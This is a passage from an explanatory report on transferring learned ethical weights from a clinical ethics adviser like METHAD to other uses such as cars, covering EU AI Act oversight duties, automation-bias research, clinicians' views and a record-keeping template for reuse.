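The law also sets fixed limits for some chatbots. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. A company that adopted the clinic's rule about fully autonomous refusals couldn't use it to skip the referral, however clearly the user declined help.

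### What European law requires of the overseer

Under the current text of the EU's AI Act, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Organisations that use such systems must have competent overseers and keep logs for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*).

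None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

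The EU AI Act's requirements won't apply equally to medical devices and cars. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices fully under the Act. On 3 December, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate the medical device rules, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports, but this is only a negotiating position. The Act leaves cars mostly to their own safety laws, so its article on human oversight doesn't apply to them directly. For ordinary chatbots, the main requirement is to tell people they are dealing with a machine.

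Whether a program like METHAD would count as a medical device depends largely on its stated purpose. Software that advises on a particular patient's treatment might well qualify and so be subject to the oversight rules, while a teaching tool for medical students probably wouldn't, even if it used the same 54 connections.

The record-keeping rules can conflict with the needs of a transfer. New cars in the EU must have a drowsiness warning system, and vehicle safety law requires it to delete its data immediately after processing and keep them from third parties. This protects drivers' privacy, but it means the company can't simply collect every refusal from its customers' cars to refit the weights later, and would have to recruit volunteers for a study.

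*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for putting most of the burden on the system's provider, although both the system's design and the setting in which people use it can cause automation bias. It also argues that a duty to make overseers aware of the bias is hard to enforce. That seems right, because a warning on the screen might satisfy the law's wording even if it changed nobody's decisions.

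### Whether reviewers catch bad advice

Suppose an adviser agrees with a panel of ethicists in 75% of cases, as METHAD did in testing, and a clinician reviews every recommendation. There are only two options, so overturning a wrong recommendation always produces the right one. In 100 cases, the reviewer can correct up to 25 mistakes but can also spoil up to 75 good recommendations. Review improves the results only if

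25 × (share of bad advice overturned) > 75 × (share of good advice overturned)

The reviewer must therefore overturn bad advice at more than three times the rate of good advice. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19. Review is less likely to improve decisions when the adviser is more accurate, though an adviser that rarely errs may still need an overseer to catch its few most serious mistakes.

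Medical studies suggest that reviewers often fail to correct wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 80% and 20% of the time. If clinicians reviewing the ethical adviser's suggestions did as well as the very experienced radiologists, they would be right in about 73 cases out of 100, compared with 75 if they always followed the advice.

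Explaining the advice may not solve this. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), clinicians received advice from a deliberately biased model, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Pictures showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model didn't significantly reduce this drop. The rules and weights in earlier examples might help more because they are much easier to read than such pictures, but that needs testing.

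People can also ignore good advice. Hildt describes a program that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers when it suspected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it had recognised more cases than the dispatchers, and faster. But in a randomised trial with live calls, dispatchers who received the alerts didn't identify significantly more cases than those without them. Hildt suggests the dispatchers lacked training or didn't trust a program that gave no reasons. The program also raised many false alarms, which would have sent ambulances to people who didn't need them.

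Unlike most moral dilemmas, these tasks have a correct answer that someone can look up. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl studied moral advice in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, along with advice from ChatGPT, which had argued for both sides on different occasions. The advice shifted participants' judgements even when they knew that it came from a chatbot, yet 80% said that they would have judged the same way without it. A reviewer's claim to have judged independently is therefore weak evidence that they did.

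None of these studies used weights or rules carried over from another application. They still matter for transfer, because a company may hope that a human reviewer will catch the mistakes borrowed weights cause. The company could test this by slipping known mistakes into the program's advice, including some that arise only in the new application. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts such experiments with checklists, which are cheaper but can't measure whether oversight works. Reviewers in a clinic could also write down their own verdict before they see the program's, but a driver with ten seconds wouldn't have time to.

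### What clinicians think of ethical advice from software

Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, reviewed 44 publications on the subject. Twenty were commentaries, and only one article was based on empirical research. Most discussed either METHAD or the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposed program that would estimate what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. The publications therefore show which arguments people find worth making, but provide almost no evidence about what happens when a hospital uses such a program.

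Supporters and critics both appealed to patient autonomy. Supporters thought software could predict patients' wishes better than relatives do, while critics feared it would reduce a person to statistics about similar people. Some hoped it would ease the burden on relatives who have to decide, but others expected it to add to relatives' distress when it disagreed with them. Some also worried that clinicians would lose their skill at handling hard cases if they stopped practising it, and would then be less able to notice when the software was wrong.

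The main liability concern is that hospitals, insurers or companies could adjust a program to favour their budgets. An autonomy weight of 3 looks the same whether it came from clinicians' verdicts or from a manager who wanted fewer expensive treatments. A reviewer can tell which only from a record of the cases behind it. Yet Benzinger and colleagues found that the publications they reviewed contained little discussion of whether anyone could explain or answer for such a program's advice.

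Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists in Germany about software that predicts patients' preferences, for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*. Predicting preferences is a different task from weighing principles, so the answers are only indirect evidence about learned weights. The physicians were sceptical but did not reject the idea. In their written comments, 146 mentioned a loss of humanity in decisions, 55 feared that doctors would rely on the software too much, and 46 worried about wrong predictions. However, 122 expected faster decisions and 88 expected more objective ones.

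The physicians viewed human ethics consultants more favorably. About 82% had access to a consultation service, and 59% of those had used it. Among the physicians without one, 92% saw a need for it. One participant valued these meetings because the team and the family step back from pressures of time and money to ask whether they are doing what the patient wants. A program that returns a number between 0 and 1 doesn't provide that discussion, even if its number agrees with the committee's conclusion.

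### Whether medicine's principles depend on its institutions

Sanderson and colleagues' warning about differences between medicine and AI development follows an argument that the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Mittelstadt noticed that many AI ethics codes had settled on principles much like those of medical ethics, and argued that they wouldn't work as well, for four reasons:

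- Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. AI developers often have to serve their employer's interests, which can conflict with those of users.
- Medicine has a long professional history that has turned broad ideals into detailed standards of good conduct.
- Medicine has tested ways of applying principles in practice, such as ethics committees and professional review.
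- A doctor who violates the standards can face a lawsuit or lose the licence to practise. AI developers had few comparable sanctions.

When a clinician asks the religious patient to think again, the patient has good reason to believe that she is concerned for his health. The tired driver has less reason to listen if the car recommends a stop at a service station that pays the carmaker for each visit. The tags for asking again could be the same in both cases. The clinic's annotators had no reason to tag a conflict of interest, so the weights can't reflect it.

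Carissa Véliz drew a more hopeful lesson from the same comparison in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* (2019), proposing that technology companies adopt medicine's ethical codes, ethics committees and respect for autonomy. Mittelstadt would largely agree, and suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems. Elizabeth Seger replied in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) that high-level principles are valuable mainly for their influence on the culture of AI development, more than for the rules people derive from them. This is a fair defence of publishing principles, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a weight of 2 for autonomy is right for a car.

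Legal changes have weakened Mittelstadt's point about accountability. The Product Liability Directive gives injured people a claim against software makers, and Italy can now prosecute people who leave out required oversight. But these laws punish failures only once danger has arisen, and they don't give a carmaker a duty of loyalty like a doctor's. Mittelstadt's argument also understates the competing interests in medicine, since hospitals have budgets and some doctors earn more by treating more. The rest of the argument is a good reason to ask, before any transfer to another application, whose interests the new adviser serves.

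### What to record before reuse

A team that passes on a learned trade-off should attach a short record that the next team can check. For the invented clinic, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the clinic's weights |
|---|---|
| Origin of the cases | Verdicts from 100 clinicians on patients who refused treatment; harm to the patient only |
| Permitted uses | Advice to clinicians on whether to try again; no decisions that endanger other people |
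| Fixed legal limits | No treatment of a competent adult without consent, subject to listed exceptions; country and date of legal check |
| Reviewer | A named clinician who can reject the advice, and an ethics committee for disputed cases |
| Triggers for a refit | A new group of patients, a missing principle, a change in the law, or too many errors in a regular test |

The first entry should include the tags, the percentages, the scale and the formula, because the weights 1, 1.5 and 2 mean little without them. It should also state who was never asked. The carmaker would learn from this row alone that the weights do not cover pedestrians.

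For the car, the reviewer's entry needs at least two names: the driver, who can overrule a single recommendation, and someone at the company, who needs the authority to withdraw the feature if it starts giving dangerous advice. The provider's contract with the clinic should also specify who must report a fault to whom, since a mistake found in one application may affect the other.

To decide when to refit the weights, it is better to have experts judge a random sample of cases without seeing the advice than to rely only on how often reviewers overrule it. A low override count could mean that the weights work well or that reviewers have stopped thinking about the advice. Suppose the advice differed from the experts' judgments in 15% of cases during the original test. If nothing had changed, a new sample of 100 cases would usually contain between 8 and 22 disagreements, so 25 would be a good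 reason to investigate. Even one unlawful recommendation should be enough to stop using the weights until someone has found the cause.

The company should describe planned refits in its first risk assessment, because a change it foresaw is less likely to count as a substantial modification. It should also keep the record much longer than the six months the AI Act requires for logs, because under the European Union directive an injured person generally has up to ten years after a product reaches the market to begin a claim, and up to 25 if the injury was slow to appear. By then, the engineers who chose the weights may have left, and the record may be the only way to explain their choice to a court.
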